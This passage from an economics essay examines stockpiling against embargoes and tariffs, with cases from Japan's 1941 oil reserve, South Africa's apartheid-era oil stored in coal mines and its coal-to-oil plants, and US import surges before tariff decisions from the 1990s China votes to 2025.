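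The notice period for oil was therefore a week at most. On Anderson's or Utley's account there was none, since the president had not decided on an embargo, and Tokyo could not have timed its purchases to one. Even a last-minute rush would have added little, because a week's imports at the 1940 rate were about 0.7 million barrels, less than 2% of the reserve.

American officials also misjudged how Japan was likely to respond. State Department officials argued in a 1941 paper that Germany's attack on the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely, for the time being, to answer an oil embargo by attacking the Dutch East Indies. If American officials also believed the attaché's higher estimate of Japan's stock, they would have expected the Japanese government to have more than two years to reconsider, but it was working to a much shorter timetable.

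### The reserve as a deadline

Japan's government and military high command settled policy at joint conferences, then took it to the Emperor for approval. On 6 September 1941 they obtained approval for war if diplomacy failed, to start in late October, a date they later moved to December. Wolborsky, drawing on the conference records, reports that the military pressed for an early deadline, arguing that the United States would only grow stronger, while Japan's liquid fuel stocks would be severely depleted by mid-1942 even if civilians used none. Teiichi Suzuki, head of the government's Planning Board, told the leaders that they had expected such a situation to arise eventually.

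After Prime Minister Konoye resigned in October, Suzuki and the navy judged that synthetic fuel could not meet Japan's needs in time. The army, led by the new prime minister, Hideki Tojo, presented plans to seize and run the Dutch oilfields. The leaders thought that without these oilfields, Japan could fight the United States for two years at best.

A country that plans to fight has to act before its tanks are empty, because the war itself needs fuel. If it holds a stock *S*, needs *R* to start the war and uses *d* a month while it waits, it can wait

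(*S* − *R*)/*d* months.

Japan had 43 million barrels in stock, and its reserves were falling by 3.1 million a month. If its commanders had wanted 36 million barrels left when war began, they could have waited just over two months, until early October. If rationing had slowed the fall to 1.8 million a month, they could have waited almost four months, until late November. The 36 million figure is only illustrative, but the example shows how a reserve that would last more than a year could leave only a few months for diplomacy.

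Japan's leaders estimated that the oil stock would last two years under sanctions, and also that Japan could fight for two years without new oil. At least one of these estimates was probably wrong, because a fleet at war burns far more oil than one that mostly stays in port.

A larger stock would have given Japan more time to negotiate, but also let it fight for longer. In the deterrence models described earlier, the buyer uses its stock to wait out an embargo. Japan's leaders could also use theirs to seize another source of supply.

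Even after seizing the oilfields, Japan needed tankers to carry the oil home. Okazaki and Okubo relate that Atsushi Oi, a naval officer, warned before the war that transport would be the hardest part, but his colleagues did not accept the argument. In October 1941 the military predicted that Japan would lose 800,000 to a million tons of merchant shipping a year. In the third quarter of 1943, Japan lost more than 600,000 tons of cargo ships alone. Oil imports that year were 39% of the 1940 level, and in the first half of 1945 there were none.

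### The case against oil as the cause

Japan's shrinking oil reserve better explains why its leaders felt they had to choose in the autumn of 1941 than why they chose war over withdrawing from China. Vice Admiral Hoshina, of the navy's Naval Affairs Bureau, later attributed the decision for war to "the stoppage of oil imports", but Roosevelt had offered to resume supplies if Japan withdrew from China, and Japan's leaders refused.

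Wolborsky emphasises politics inside Japan in explaining that choice. The army had built its power on the conquests in China and would have lost face and influence at home by retreating. The navy, which was politically weaker, wanted its own success and had staked its standing on Indochina. Neither service could accept American terms without a serious loss, however much fuel it had.

The southward advance also began before the embargo. Japan occupied northern Indochina in September 1940, partly as a base for expansion towards oil, rubber and aluminium ore. It entered southern Indochina while it could still buy American oil, and that move led to the freeze. Okazaki and Okubo describe a cycle in which Japanese aggression brought sanctions, and sanctions strengthened the case for more conquest. The early, partial American measures may have made this worse. Okazaki and Okubo cite the historian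 Akio Watanabe, who argues that such measures helped hardliners in Tokyo who thought Japan could cope with sanctions for a while and then become self-sufficient by taking Western colonies in Southeast Asia.

Tokyo also had a military reason to hurry. American naval strength was growing, and a later war would have been harder to win even with full oil tanks. The conference arguments for an early deadline relied on both oil and the naval balance, so it is difficult to say how much oil mattered on its own.

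The freeze also stopped far more than oil. According to World News Research, a website that appears to repeat the historian Edward Miller's work, losing access to dollars threatened Japan with economic disaster within a few years and might have reduced living standards to those of India or China. This is a weak source for a large claim, and the estimate is openly speculative. But if the claim is broadly right, a bigger oil reserve would have postponed the fuel shortage without relieving the wider economic pressure.

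### Germany, Italy and Mulder's wider claim

In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the Cornell University historian Nicholas Mulder argues that the League of Nations' threat of economic sanctions between the wars, which was meant to deter aggression, instead encouraged Germany, Italy and Japan to make themselves self-sufficient, partly by conquering territory with the resources they lacked. The Allied blockade of the First World War had contributed to the deaths of 300,000 to 400,000 civilians in Germany and Austria-Hungary, according to a review published by the CIA.

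Italy is the clearest case of a state that faced League of Nations sanctions. When it invaded Ethiopia in 1935, three-quarters of the world's states cut off most of their trade with it. The Strategist's *From the bookshelf* recounts that Italy had prepared for shortages and completed the conquest. Germany then drew up a national plan for what it called resilience against blockade.

Germany relied less on stored oil than Japan did and more on making its own. In August 1939 it held 16.6 million barrels of fuel, according to a post-war British report whose figures *Oil & War* reproduces. It expected to use about 177,000 barrels a day in wartime and to produce 70,000 at home, so the stock would have lasted about five months. Outsiders overestimated this reserve too. During the war, *Time* cited an estimate of 33 million barrels, about twice the post-war figure.

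| | Germany, August 1939 | Japan, August 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil stock | 16.6 million barrels | 43 million barrels |
| Months of cover after home output | 5 | 14 to 16 at earlier rates of use |
| Home output as a share of need | 40% (of expected wartime use) | 9% (of 1940 supply) |

The difference between Germany and Japan came from synthetic plants, which produced about 74,000 barrels a day in Germany in 1940. Japan got only 4,000 from synthetics and substitutes. Even so, Germany remained short of oil and planned to take the Soviet fields in the Caucasus. German planners wrote in late 1941 that access to these fields could make Europe "independent, in the future, of any coalition of maritime powers". That is close to the motive Mulder describes, although by then Germany was responding to an actual blockade rather than a threat.

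The Japanese record gives Mulder's argument some support. Okazaki and Okubo find that Tokyo left the League in 1933 partly because it thought leaving would reduce the risk of sanctions. A committee of the Planning Board later studied the sanctions on Italy to prepare for similar ones against Japan. But the threat of sanctions often looked weak. In 1932, after the League had failed to act over Manchuria, Britain's cabinet secretary, Maurice Hankey, wrote that nobody was ever likely to believe in sanctions again. Ishihara's plans for self-sufficiency grew out of Germany's wartime experience of blockade, and they would have made sense to an officer expecting a long war whether or not the League existed.

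The main difficulty with the thesis is that a government planning to conquer its neighbours has good reason to expect a blockade, so it will store fuel and build synthetic fuel plants even if no one threatens it in peacetime. Large stocks are therefore consistent with both fear of sanctions and plans for war. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, Mulder also gives weight to the Great Depression as an opening for the three powers to challenge the existing order. The collapse of world trade would have made self-sufficiency more attractive even without a threat of sanctions.

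Tocqueville 21's *Economic Sanctions and the Backlash to Liberal Internationalism* notes that Mulder's examples of successful sanctions all involved fairly weak regional powers: Yugoslavia and Greece in the 1920s, and Spain after its civil war. In 1940 Britain and the United States helped keep Spain out of the war by threatening to cut off its oil. Spain was too exhausted by its civil war to seize an oilfield.

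## South Africa's oil reserve under embargo

South Africa had much more warning than Japan. The United Nations first called for an oil embargo in 1963, oil producers first imposed one in 1973, and South Africa was storing crude for half of the time in between. The country had plenty of coal but had found no oil worth producing. The governments behind the embargo objected to apartheid, the system of racial segregation under which a white minority ruled, and to South Africa's control of neighbouring Namibia.

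### A long warning and a partial embargo

On 13 November 1963 the UN General Assembly, in a resolution on Namibia, urged all states to stop supplying South Africa with petroleum. A UN expert committee again stressed the importance of an oil embargo in 1965, but the Security Council, which can bind member states, took no action because a few member states objected. The UN Special Committee against Apartheid's *Special report on oil sanctions against South Africa* (1978) gives this history and adds that South Africa then began to stockpile oil "at great expense". In November 1973 Arab heads of state decided on a complete oil embargo against South Africa. The General Assembly repeated its call on 9 November 1976 and 14 December 1977, the second time also asking for an end to investment in South Africa's oil industry.

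The Security Council never made the oil embargo binding. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Lifts Most of Its S. Africa Sanctions* (1993) still called it voluntary, in contrast to the mandatory arms embargo. The UN General Assembly (1993) voted on 8 October to end the oil embargo once a multiracial transitional council began work, which it did in December.

Iran, a large producer, stayed out of the embargo for the first few years. Desai's *The Present in the Past* reports that Iran increased its sales to South Africa in 1973 and kept selling after the other members of OPEC joined the embargo in 1977. The sales ended with the revolution of 1979, so South Africa had six years under an embargo in which a friendly supplier could help fill its stores. After that, it bought much of its oil through traders and other intermediaries, who charged a premium for the risk.

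### Oil in coal mines

*Shah of Ogies and his field of black gold* (Soggot, 1996) describes how the government bought four coal mines near Ogies, east of Johannesburg, from 1967 onwards. Starting in 1968, it piped crude from the port of Durban and poured it straight into the workings. Groundwater in the surrounding earth kept the oil in, so the main requirement for a mine was a high enough water table. At their fullest, the four mines held 118 million barrels, about a year's consumption, and tanks on the coast at Saldanha Bay brought the total to 18 months' worth.

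The site was very cheap to run, costing just under R1 million a year in 1996, or less than four cents for each of the 27 million barrels left. However, about 5.5 million barrels lay beyond the reach of the pumps, in hollows in the uneven floors of two mines, a drawback that a tank does not have.

The Strategic Fuel Fund, a state body, bought the oil, and secrecy laws covered everything it did. One of its later managers worked at a nearby mine and drove past the control building every day, but still did not know in 1989 what it was for. *Oil Sales May Boost Rdp* (Payne, 1994) reports that the government first disclosed the size of the reserve in December 1993. All earlier figures are outside estimates, and the most detailed are in the CIA's *South Africa* reports of 1980, 1985 and 1986.

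| Source | Stock (million barrels) | Cover at normal use | Cover with savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, January 1980 | 150, of which 50 at refineries | almost 16 months | 24 to 36 months with strict rationing |
| CIA, June 1985 | more than 230 | more than 3 years | at least 6 years, with a new coal-to-oil plant |
| CIA, August 1986 | about 200 | 3 years | at least 5 years, with new coal and gas plants |
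| Payne, for the peak around 1989 | 150 | not given | not given |
| Energy minister, December 1993 | 77 | 8.5 months of imports | not given |

The CIA's 1985 estimate of 230 million barrels looks too high. TopAuto's *South Africa’s new plan to avoid fuel shortages* gives Saldanha's capacity as 45 million barrels, while Soggot gives it as about half that of the mines. By either figure, the mines and Saldanha together could hold roughly 165 to 175 million, so South Africa would have needed to store at least another 55 million in tanks elsewhere. That is just possible if the CIA counted the refineries' working stocks, but oil companies need most of those to keep fuel moving. Soggot dates the Saldanha tanks to 1987, two years after the estimate, although TopAuto implies that they were built in the 1970s.

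How long the reserve would have lasted is even less certain than its size. The minister's figures imply imports of about 300,000 barrels a day in 1993, whereas the CIA's estimate of three years' cover implies only about 210,000. Growth in demand after 1985 must explain some of the difference. At the 1993 rate, 150 million barrels would have lasted under 17 months, and 230 million about 25 months. South African officials said in the mid-1980s that they could outlast an embargo of five to seven years, and the CIA believed them. But a government under threat of an embargo benefits if foreigners think its reserve is large, and outsiders could not check the officials' claim.

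### Fuel from coal

Sasol, a state company until 1979, had been making liquid fuel from coal since 1955. Its first plant eventually reached a capacity of about 14,000 barrels a day. Two more, of about 45,000 barrels a day each, started up in 1980 and 1982. The CIA estimated in 1985 that the three plants supplied about 40% of the country's liquid fuel, and in 1986 that they supplied 30 to 40%. The lower end of that range seems safer, because their combined capacity of 104,000 barrels a day was 32% of the 320,000 that South Africa used in 1978.

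A reserve only has to cover what the plants can't make. If the country holds *S* barrels, uses *C* a day and makes *Y* a day from coal, the reserve lasts

*S*/(*C* − *Y*) days.

The table applies this to 150 million barrels and consumption at the 1978 rate. It assumes that the plants run at full capacity and that any fuel can replace any other.

| Coal-to-oil plants running | Months of cover at normal use | Months of cover if use falls by a fifth |
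|---|---|---|
| First only | 16 | 20 |
| First and second | 19 | 25 |
| All three | 23 | 32 |
| Three and a planned fourth | 29 | 46 |

Rationing and synthetic fuel reinforce each other. Cutting consumption by a fifth makes the reserve last four months longer when only the small first plant is running, but seventeen months longer when there are four plants, because the same saving is then a much larger share of what the reserve has to supply.

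The fourth plant had not been built, but the reserve could have lasted through its construction, which the CIA thought could take as little as two years. With three plants running and consumption down by a fifth, South Africa would have used about 111 million barrels in those two years. The remaining 39 million would have lasted one more year with the new plant running. Starting with 230 million barrels instead of 150 million gives about five years in all instead of three, so the CIA's six-year estimate depends heavily on its doubtful figure for the stock.

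The plants that made fuel from coal produced too little diesel for lorries, tractors and locomotives, and some engines ran badly on the diesel they did produce. Stored crude helped because an ordinary refinery could turn part of it into diesel. The government also planned a plant at Mossel Bay to make diesel from offshore gas.

The plants also depended on foreign firms. An American company managed the contracts for the second, and West German and French companies supplied much of the equipment. A state trying to stop South Africa from replacing imported oil could have embargoed the machinery. The General Assembly requested a similar measure in 1977, a ban on investment, but the plant opened anyway. In Bahel's model, the push for a substitute grows as the reserve runs down. South Africa, however, built its second plant while it was still filling the mines, probably because a plant takes years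 to build and it had been warned so far in advance.

After apartheid, the government continued to consider its crude reserve and the synthetic fuel industry together. A draft policy from the South African government (2013) quotes a commitment in a 1998 white paper to take the industry's capacity into account when setting the level of the reserve.

### What the preparations cost

By the end of 1979 South Africa had spent an estimated $2 billion on stockpiles of civilian goods. Oil accounted for 80 to 90% of this, or $1.6 to $1.8 billion, and part of the money came from a tax on fuel at the pump. South Africa's second coal-to-oil plant cost $2.9 billion. If the third, which used the same design, cost about as much, the two plants together cost more than three times as much as the oil stockpile.

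An annual charge of 10% on $2.9 billion comes to about $18 for each barrel the plant produces, before the cost of coal and wages. Payne gives the 1994 price of crude as $18 a barrel. The plant makes finished fuel, which is worth more than crude, but synthetic fuel was clearly expensive insurance once oil was cheap.

The premium on imported oil was probably the largest cost. President P. W. Botha said in 1986 that South Africa had paid R22 billion more for oil between 1973 and 1984 than it normally would have, or about R1.8 billion a year. Most writers repeat this figure, some mistakenly in dollars. Botha gave no breakdown, so it is unclear what price he counted as normal or whether the total included oil for the reserve. Motorists paid much of the premium. According to Politicsweb's *BP in SA in the final decade of apartheid*, the state fund covered the premiums that oil companies would otherwise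 have paid and recovered the money through fuel levies.

South Africa could not recover the premium it had paid, but the plants kept producing and the government could sell the oil. The 77 million barrels left in 1993 were worth about $1.4 billion at $18 each. In 1995 the fund paid the treasury R2 billion, nearly all of it from selling stock. On the reserve, the country mainly lost the use of its money. At 5% interest, the $1.7 billion tied up for fifteen years would have earned another $1.8 billion.

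The money tied up in the oil reserve would have been useful in 1985, when foreign banks stopped renewing loans and South Africa suspended principal repayments on $14 billion of debt. The country's gold and foreign currency had been worth only $3.1 billion at the end of 1984. Even at the low price of 1994, 150 million barrels of oil would have been worth $2.7 billion.

### Did the reserve defeat the embargo?

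South Africa never ran out of oil, and it still had more than it wanted when the embargo ended. Its stock seems to have been about 150 million barrels in 1979 and about the same at its peak around 1989. If those estimates are roughly right, South Africa can't have survived the ten hardest years of the embargo by living off its reserve. The stock fell by half only between 1989 and 1993, as the political pressure eased.

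The CIA wrote in 1985 that South Africa had imported enough oil, at premium prices, for both its normal needs and its reserve. In 1980 it had called widespread compliance with sanctions an unrealistic assumption. South Africa had prepared for a ban, but the embargo worked more like a tariff whose proceeds went to traders instead of a foreign treasury.

A reserve is worth much less against a higher price, because each stored barrel can save the premium only once. The coal plants saved the premium on up to 38 million barrels a year, so they were more useful than the reserve against the embargo that South Africa actually faced.

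However, Botha also said that the country had at times had only enough oil for a week. If that was true of the whole stock, either the CIA's estimate for 1979 must be badly wrong or the shortage came early, before much oil had been stored in the mines. Botha may have meant only oil outside the strategic reserve. He was also telling a newspaper, the Windhoek Advertiser, how much the country had suffered, which is a reason to give the remark little weight.

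The reserve might still have deterred a binding embargo by persuading other governments that it would be pointless. Deterrence can't explain why the Security Council refused to act in 1965, three years before the first oil went into the mines, but the argument is stronger for the 1980s. In a 1986 assessment, the CIA told American officials that tough sanctions had "few likely rewards", partly because of South Africa's preparations, including the oil stockpile. Western governments had many other reasons to oppose sanctions, including large investments in the country, so the reserve probably supported a decision they would have made anyway.

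### Did the cost make the embargo work?

Although oil kept reaching South Africa, the embargo can also be judged by what the country had to pay. The economist Peter van Bergeijk, whom Desai quotes, put the direct cost in the 1980s at about the size of South Africa's foreign debt, which was $15 to $20 billion by the end of the decade. That averages $1.5 to $2 billion a year, or 3 to 4% of the country's 1985 output of $54 billion, which is more than most sanctions cost their target when they fail to stop trade.

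Van Bergeijk goes further and argues that without the oil embargo the debt crisis of 1985 would probably not have happened. The premium did use up foreign currency that the country later needed. But the CIA traced the crisis to a boom that the government had allowed because it expected gold prices to rise, a shift to short-term loans (which grew from 38% of foreign bank debt in 1979 to 66% in 1984), and the banks' alarm at the unrest in black townships. An extra few billion dollars might have delayed the crisis but would not have calmed the banks.

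The burden of the premium also depended on the gold price, because gold earned nearly half of South Africa's export income. TIME's *A Golden Bonanza* describes South Africa prospering under the Arab embargo because higher oil prices had helped push the gold price up even faster. Gold averaged $608 an ounce in 1980 and $376 in 1982, so an oil bill that was easy to pay in 1980 was a strain in 1982, though the embargo had not changed.

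The countries that imposed the embargo wanted to end apartheid, so its high cost to South Africa did not by itself make it a success. By 1985, motorists and taxpayers had paid for the embargo for twelve years, and the government had not given up white rule. The CIA thought that year that the threat of sanctions gave Botha an unspoken argument for reform, but that the content of the reforms followed the government's own priorities. It also expected slower growth to hurt black South Africans most and to leave less money for their schools and housing.

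It did so within the next nine. *Sanctions as a Tool of Economic Statecraft* (McMaster, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) notes that many people regarded the sanctions on South Africa as failures in the 1980s but later credited them as a key factor in Nelson Mandela's release and the transition to democracy. This judgement covers all the sanctions, including the trade and financial measures of the mid-1980s, for which South Africa had prepared less well. The oil embargo had made the country poorer before those measures arrived and probably made them harder to withstand. Its cost alone cannot show how much it contributed to the final result, because the same years brought strikes, township revolts and a collapse of foreign lending.

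## Import surges before US tariff deadlines

The evidence on the Japanese and South African oil reserves consists of a few uncertain estimates. The data on American tariff deadlines are much better, because the government records imports of thousands of products every month and importers have faced many deadlines. The cleanest test comes from the 1990s, when the United States decided every summer whether Chinese goods would keep their normal tariffs.

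### The yearly vote on China's tariffs

The United States charged most trading partners low "normal" tariffs, also called most-favoured-nation rates. Communist countries faced the rates set by the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, which for China would have been about ten times as high on average. Under the Trade Act of 1974, a communist country could get the normal rates if it signed a trade agreement with the United States, as China did in 1980, and let its citizens emigrate freely. The president could waive the emigration condition for one year at a time.

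Alessandria and colleagues use the resulting calendar. The waiver expired on 3 July, and the president renewed it just before then. Congress had 60 days to overturn the renewal and usually voted in late July or early August. Renewal was a formality in the 1980s, but after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 Congress voted on it every year. The House of Representatives passed bills to end China's normal rates in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate did not sustain them.

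Importers therefore knew the date to within a few weeks. They also knew exactly how much the tariff might rise, because Congress had set the higher rates in 1930, long before anyone could have lobbied over Chinese imports. The threatened rise was 31 percentage points for the median product, less than 5 for a tenth of products, and more than 60 for another tenth. Only the probability of the rise was unknown, so the amount that importers bought early can be used to estimate how likely they thought it was.

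### What importers did before and after the vote

Alessandria and colleagues used data on monthly imports from 1991 to 2007 in 1,812 product categories. For each month, they compared average imports over the three months ending then with the average over three months about half a year earlier. For June, for example, they compared April to June with the previous November to January.

The method has to remove normal seasonal variation in imports from China. To account for seasonal demand in the United States, such as for Christmas toys, the authors compared imports from China with imports from the rest of the world. They accounted for seasonal supply, such as factory closures at Chinese New Year, by comparing China's exports to the United States with its exports to the European Union. They also compared the 1990s with the years after China joined the World Trade Organization, when the threat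 of higher tariffs had gone. Finally, they checked whether any remaining seasonal pattern was stronger in products that faced a larger tariff rise.

Imports of the more threatened products began to grow faster in May. Growth peaked in June, and a slump followed from November to February. For the median product, growth was 8% higher at the peak and 8% lower at the bottom. In the version that Alessandria and colleagues published in 2024, the full swing equals 62% of the possible tariff change, so a threatened rise of 10% produced a swing of about 6%.

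This is a swing in growth rates, and the swing in the amount imported was smaller. As a share of the year's total, the median product's three-month imports were only about 4% above normal in June and almost 5% below in January. An extra 4% for three months is about four days' supply. The result also depends somewhat on the comparison group. The swing is 58% of the tariff change when the only comparison is imports from other countries, and 102% when it is Chinese exports to Europe, but the pattern appears in every version. The 2021 draft by Alessandria and colleagues also finds it in quantities but not in prices, so importers were buying more goods, not just paying more for them.

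### The model behind the 3.2%

Turning the swing into a probability requires a model of when firms order. In the paper's model, which is a standard one, each order carries a fixed cost for shipping and paperwork, so a firm lets its stock fall to a lower limit, *s*, and then orders enough to bring it back to an upper level, *S*. Goods take a month to arrive and sales vary at random, so the firm never plans to let its stock run down to zero.

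Suppose a firm sells 10 units a month, reorders when it has 15 left and fills up to 45. It then orders about 30 units every three months. As a possible tariff approaches, the firm raises both limits, perhaps to 25 and 60. If it has 20 units in stock, it would normally wait, but now it immediately orders 40. If Congress then renews the normal rates, the firm returns to its old limits with 60 units in stock and doesn't need to reorder for four and a half months. Across many firms, this produces a surge in imports before the vote and a slump after it, even though the tariff never changed.

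The numbers in this example are illustrative, but simulations of the full model behave the same way. With a 50% chance of a 10% tariff, the average firm's stock relative to its sales peaks at 35% above normal, which adds a little over a month of sales to the usual three and a half. Imports start to rise only two or three months before the decision, although the simulated firms have a year's notice. Stocks and imports return to normal within about five months of the decision, before the next year's threat.

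The paper then simulates 300 products with the threatened tariffs and the ordering patterns seen in the data, adjusting the probability until the simulated swing matches the real one, which happens at 3.2% a year. Estimated separately for each year, the probability peaked at 6 to 7% in 1994–96, after Bill Clinton had campaigned on tying China's tariffs to human rights, and was negligible for most of the late 1990s.

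The yearly estimates come from looking for a surge in imports before one date. This method will find little if importers don't know when a decision will come and so cannot time their orders to it, however worried they are. That weakness matters for other kinds of restriction. Importers seem to have stockpiled little in 1991 and 1992, although the House voted both times to raise the tariffs. The paper suggests that this is partly because the voting dragged on for months, in 1992 into the autumn.

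### Why the estimate kept falling

Alessandria and colleagues gave higher probabilities in earlier drafts. They put the yearly chance at 5.5% in the first draft, in 2019, and had raised it to about 6% by that October. The figure was 4.5% in 2021 and 3.2% from 2022 onward.

The last of these changes comes almost entirely from a revised model, since the measured swing was 63% in the 2021 draft and 62% in the next. In the 2021 model, every product had the same ordering cost and differed only in how fast it lost value in storage. In the later version, both vary across products, with values set to match how much more strongly easily stored goods respond in the data. These goods respond very strongly even to a small risk, so a lower probability is enough to produce the same average swing.

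That is only part of the explanation, because removing these differences between products from the later model raises the estimate only to 3.6%. The later model also assumes that customers react less to price, which lowers the estimate further.

The earlier fall, from 6% to 4.5%, probably does come from a change in the data. In slides from July 2020, Alessandria and colleagues reported that imports rose before the vote by 35% of the threatened tariff. The 2021 draft added the years after 2001 to the main comparison, and the rise shrank to 27%. If the estimated probability of 6% shrinks in proportion, it becomes 4.6%.

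The 3.2% therefore depends heavily on how the model describes storage. Alternative versions in the same paper give estimates from 1.5% to 4.5%, all well below the 13% that Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão inferred in 2017 from firms' decisions to start exporting. Those firms were looking many years ahead, over a period when much else changed in China's trade, while an importer deciding when to order looks only a few months ahead.

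### Storability and uncertainty

Storage costs are hard to observe for each product, so Alessandria and colleagues inferred how storable goods are from the pattern of shipments. A good that arrives in a few large consignments a year is probably stored between deliveries. By this measure, the swing was 72% of the possible tariff change for highly storable goods and 34% for hard-to-store goods. Both figures have wide margins of error, but the difference between them is statistically significant.

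The paper also tests whether importers were reacting to the average tariff they expected or to uncertainty about it. A 3.2% chance of a 31-point rise equals an expected rise of about 1 point. When the simulated firms faced a certain rise of that size instead, the swing was 79% rather than 62%, so uncertainty reduced stockpiling by about a fifth. A firm that orders early pays the fixed cost of the order and then the cost of storage, possibly for nothing, so some firms prefer to wait.

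The simple rule given earlier, that the cover worth holding is *pL*/*h*, includes no fixed ordering cost, so only the product of probability and loss matters. With a fixed cost, the size of each matters as well. A 50% chance of a 20-point tariff leads to more stockpiling than a 25% chance of a 40-point tariff, although both average 10 points, and the difference grows as the expected tariff rises. The rule is a fair approximation for threats as unlikely as the ones to China's rates, but it probably overstates how much firms buy against a remote chance of a very large loss.

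Even if the tariff never rises, the threat reduces importers' profits. In the model, a 4.5% chance of a 40-percentage-point tariff increase costs the average importer about 2% of a year's profit in extra storage and ordering, and small firms lose more. As a result, some firms that would have bought from China never start, so the threat can reduce trade over several years even if it raises trade in June.

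### Waiting for a tariff cut

Buyers who expect a tariff cut have the opposite incentive, to delay purchases. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force from 1994, removed tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Three-quarters of the goods that still had a tariff lost it in stages over up to 15 years, with each cut taking effect on 1 January. Importers knew about almost all of these cuts at least a year in advance.

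Khan and Khederlarian (2018), in *How Does Trade Respond to Anticipated Tariff Changes?*, found that American buyers ran down their stocks while waiting for tariffs on Mexican goods to fall. For each percentage point of the coming cut, imports from Mexico were 6% lower in November and December than in the middle of the year, and 12% higher in the first months after the cut. As with China, the effect was stronger for goods that store well.

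The delays distort estimates of a key number in trade economics, the elasticity of trade, which is the percentage change in imports for each 1% change in their cost. Suppose that after a one-point tariff cut, Americans' use of a Mexican good rises 2.5%, from 1,200 units in one year to 1,230 in the next. If buyers postpone 10 units of imports from December to January, imports rise 4.2%, from 1,190 to 1,240. An economist who sees only the import figures would greatly overestimate how sensitive demand is to tariffs.

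Khan and Khederlarian used each good's usual ratio of stock to sales to estimate when buyers used what they had imported. This gave a one-year elasticity of 2.5, compared with 4.2 from raw imports, so the raw figure was 68% too high. A later version of their paper puts the overstatement at 56%. The distortion fades over longer periods, because a delay of a few weeks matters less when the comparison covers many years.

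When importers buy early to avoid a tariff increase, imports rise in the year before the deadline. They then fall in the year after, as importers use up their stock. Comparing the two years therefore overstates how much the tariff reduced trade.

NAFTA also provides a rough check on the probability from the China votes, because everyone knew the cuts would happen. The full swing around a NAFTA cut was 18% for each percentage point of tariff (6% before and 12% after), compared with 0.62% for each threatened point around the China votes. If importers react in the same way to each expected point, they gave the threat a 3.4% chance of coming true. The July 2020 slides give a smaller NAFTA swing of 12.5% for each point, which implies a 5% chance. The goods and countries differ, and the response to a cut may not exactly mirror the response to a rise, but this calculation needs no inventory model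 and its result is in the same range.

### When stockpiling does not pay

Imports responded to the votes even though the expected tariff was only about one percentage point. *Import Stockpiling and Anticipated Tariff Changes* (Riker 2019), a paper from the US International Trade Commission, describes conditions in which even a 10% tariff that is certain to take effect leads to no stockpiling. The model has three periods: before the announcement, after the announcement but before the tariff, and after the tariff. Imports compete with a similar domestic product, and foreign producers charge more when buyers want more.

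In the main example, keeping a good for one period costs 5% in storage and 5% in interest. Storing it is profitable only if the price buyers pay for imports would otherwise rise by more than about 10.5%. The table shows changes from the starting level.

| Case | Imports after the announcement | Imports after the tariff | Buyers' price after the tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% tariff, storage 5% | +12% | −39% | +13% |
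| 25% tariff, storage 20% | 0 | −28% | +17% |
| 10% tariff, storage 5% | 0 | −13% | +7% |
| 25% tariff, storage 5%, foreign output hard to change | 0 | −14% | +8% |

The tariff is the same in the first two cases, so stockpiling accounts for about 11 points of the 39% fall and the tariff itself for the other 28. With a 10% tariff nobody stockpiles, because foreign producers absorb part of it by cutting their prices, and the buyer's price rises by only 7%. If foreign producers can't easily change their output, they absorb so much of a 25% tariff that stockpiling isn't profitable either.

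The contrast with the China votes comes mainly from how long buyers must hold the goods. In Riker's model, they must store them for a whole period at a cost of about 10%. Importers in the 1990s only had to move planned orders forward by a few weeks, which cost very little. Alessandria and colleagues also assume that foreign suppliers keep their prices fixed, so buyers would bear the whole tariff and gain more by avoiding it.

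### The surge of 2025

The tariffs that began in 2018 followed no fixed calendar. *Trade War and Peace* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2024) found no sign that firms saw a trade war as increasingly likely before 2018. It also found that firms at first expected the trade war to end quickly, and began to expect a long one only after 2020. These expectations affect stockpiling because a firm that expects a tariff to last six months can avoid it entirely by buying six months of supply beforehand.

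By early 2025 importers had far more reason to expect tariffs, because President Trump was openly preparing them for most of America's trading partners. Imports of goods and services reached a record $419.0 billion in March, according to *Trade Deficit Hits Record High as Imports Surge Ahead of Tariff Increase* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Newsday (2025) reported that month's trade deficit as $140.5 billion, about twice its level a year earlier. Fortune (2025) described March as probably importers' final push before the president announced the broadest tariffs in April.

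The table shows imports during the surge and the later decline. The figures come from the Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services* (2026), from later editions for March, April and July 2026, and from Metals Mine's reposts of the October, November and December 2025 editions. They are seasonally adjusted but not adjusted for prices. The figures for January, February and September 2025 and February 2026 are calculated back from the changes the agencies reported.

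| Month | Imports of goods and services ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 402 |
| February 2025 | 401 |
| March 2025 | 419 |
| September 2025 | 342 |
| October 2025 | 331 |
| November 2025 | 349 |
| December 2025 | 358 |
| January 2026 | 357 |
| February 2026 | 373 |
| March 2026 | 381 |
| April 2026 | 383 |
| May to July 2026, monthly average | 395 |

Imports in October were 21% below the March peak. They then recovered steadily, and by the summer of 2026 monthly imports were close to their level in January and February 2025.

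Medicines led the final rush of imports. Between February and March, imports of pharmaceutical preparations rose by $20.9 billion, while total goods imports rose by $17.8 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The total rose by less because January's gold inflow was fading. Imports of finished metal shapes, the category that includes gold bars, fell by $10.3 billion, and other gold imports fell by $1.8 billion. Without these two categories, goods imports would have risen by almost $30 billion, and medicines would account for about 70% of the increase. Imports of passenger cars and computer accessories each rose by about $2 billion.

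Medicines are well suited to stockpiling before a tariff deadline. They have a high value for their size, so a few aircraft can carry months of supply and a small warehouse can hold it. This fits the finding from the 1990s that imports of storable goods fluctuate the most.

The breakdown by country is also consistent with a rush to beat tariffs. Imports from Ireland, a large producer of medicines, reached $30.7 billion in March, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *March 2025 Press Highlights* (2025). Imports from Germany, Italy, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, India and Vietnam also set records. Imports from China fell to $29.4 billion, their lowest since March 2020. The United States had already raised tariffs on Chinese goods in February and again in March, so it was too late to buy many of them before tariffs rose.

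### How large the surge and the payback were

As a crude estimate, US imports in the first quarter of 2025 exceeded December 2024's pace by about $124 billion, or roughly ten days' worth of imports. The December total was about $366 billion, judging by January's record rise in goods imports. The estimate could be too high because it includes gold, or too low because it leaves out goods that importers stockpiled before the end of December.

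In the last four months of 2025, imports fell about $83 billion short of the December 2024 pace. Not all of this shortfall was due to earlier stockpiling, since the tariffs themselves also reduced imports, while spending on AI equipment raised them. The total for all goods does not show the size of each effect.

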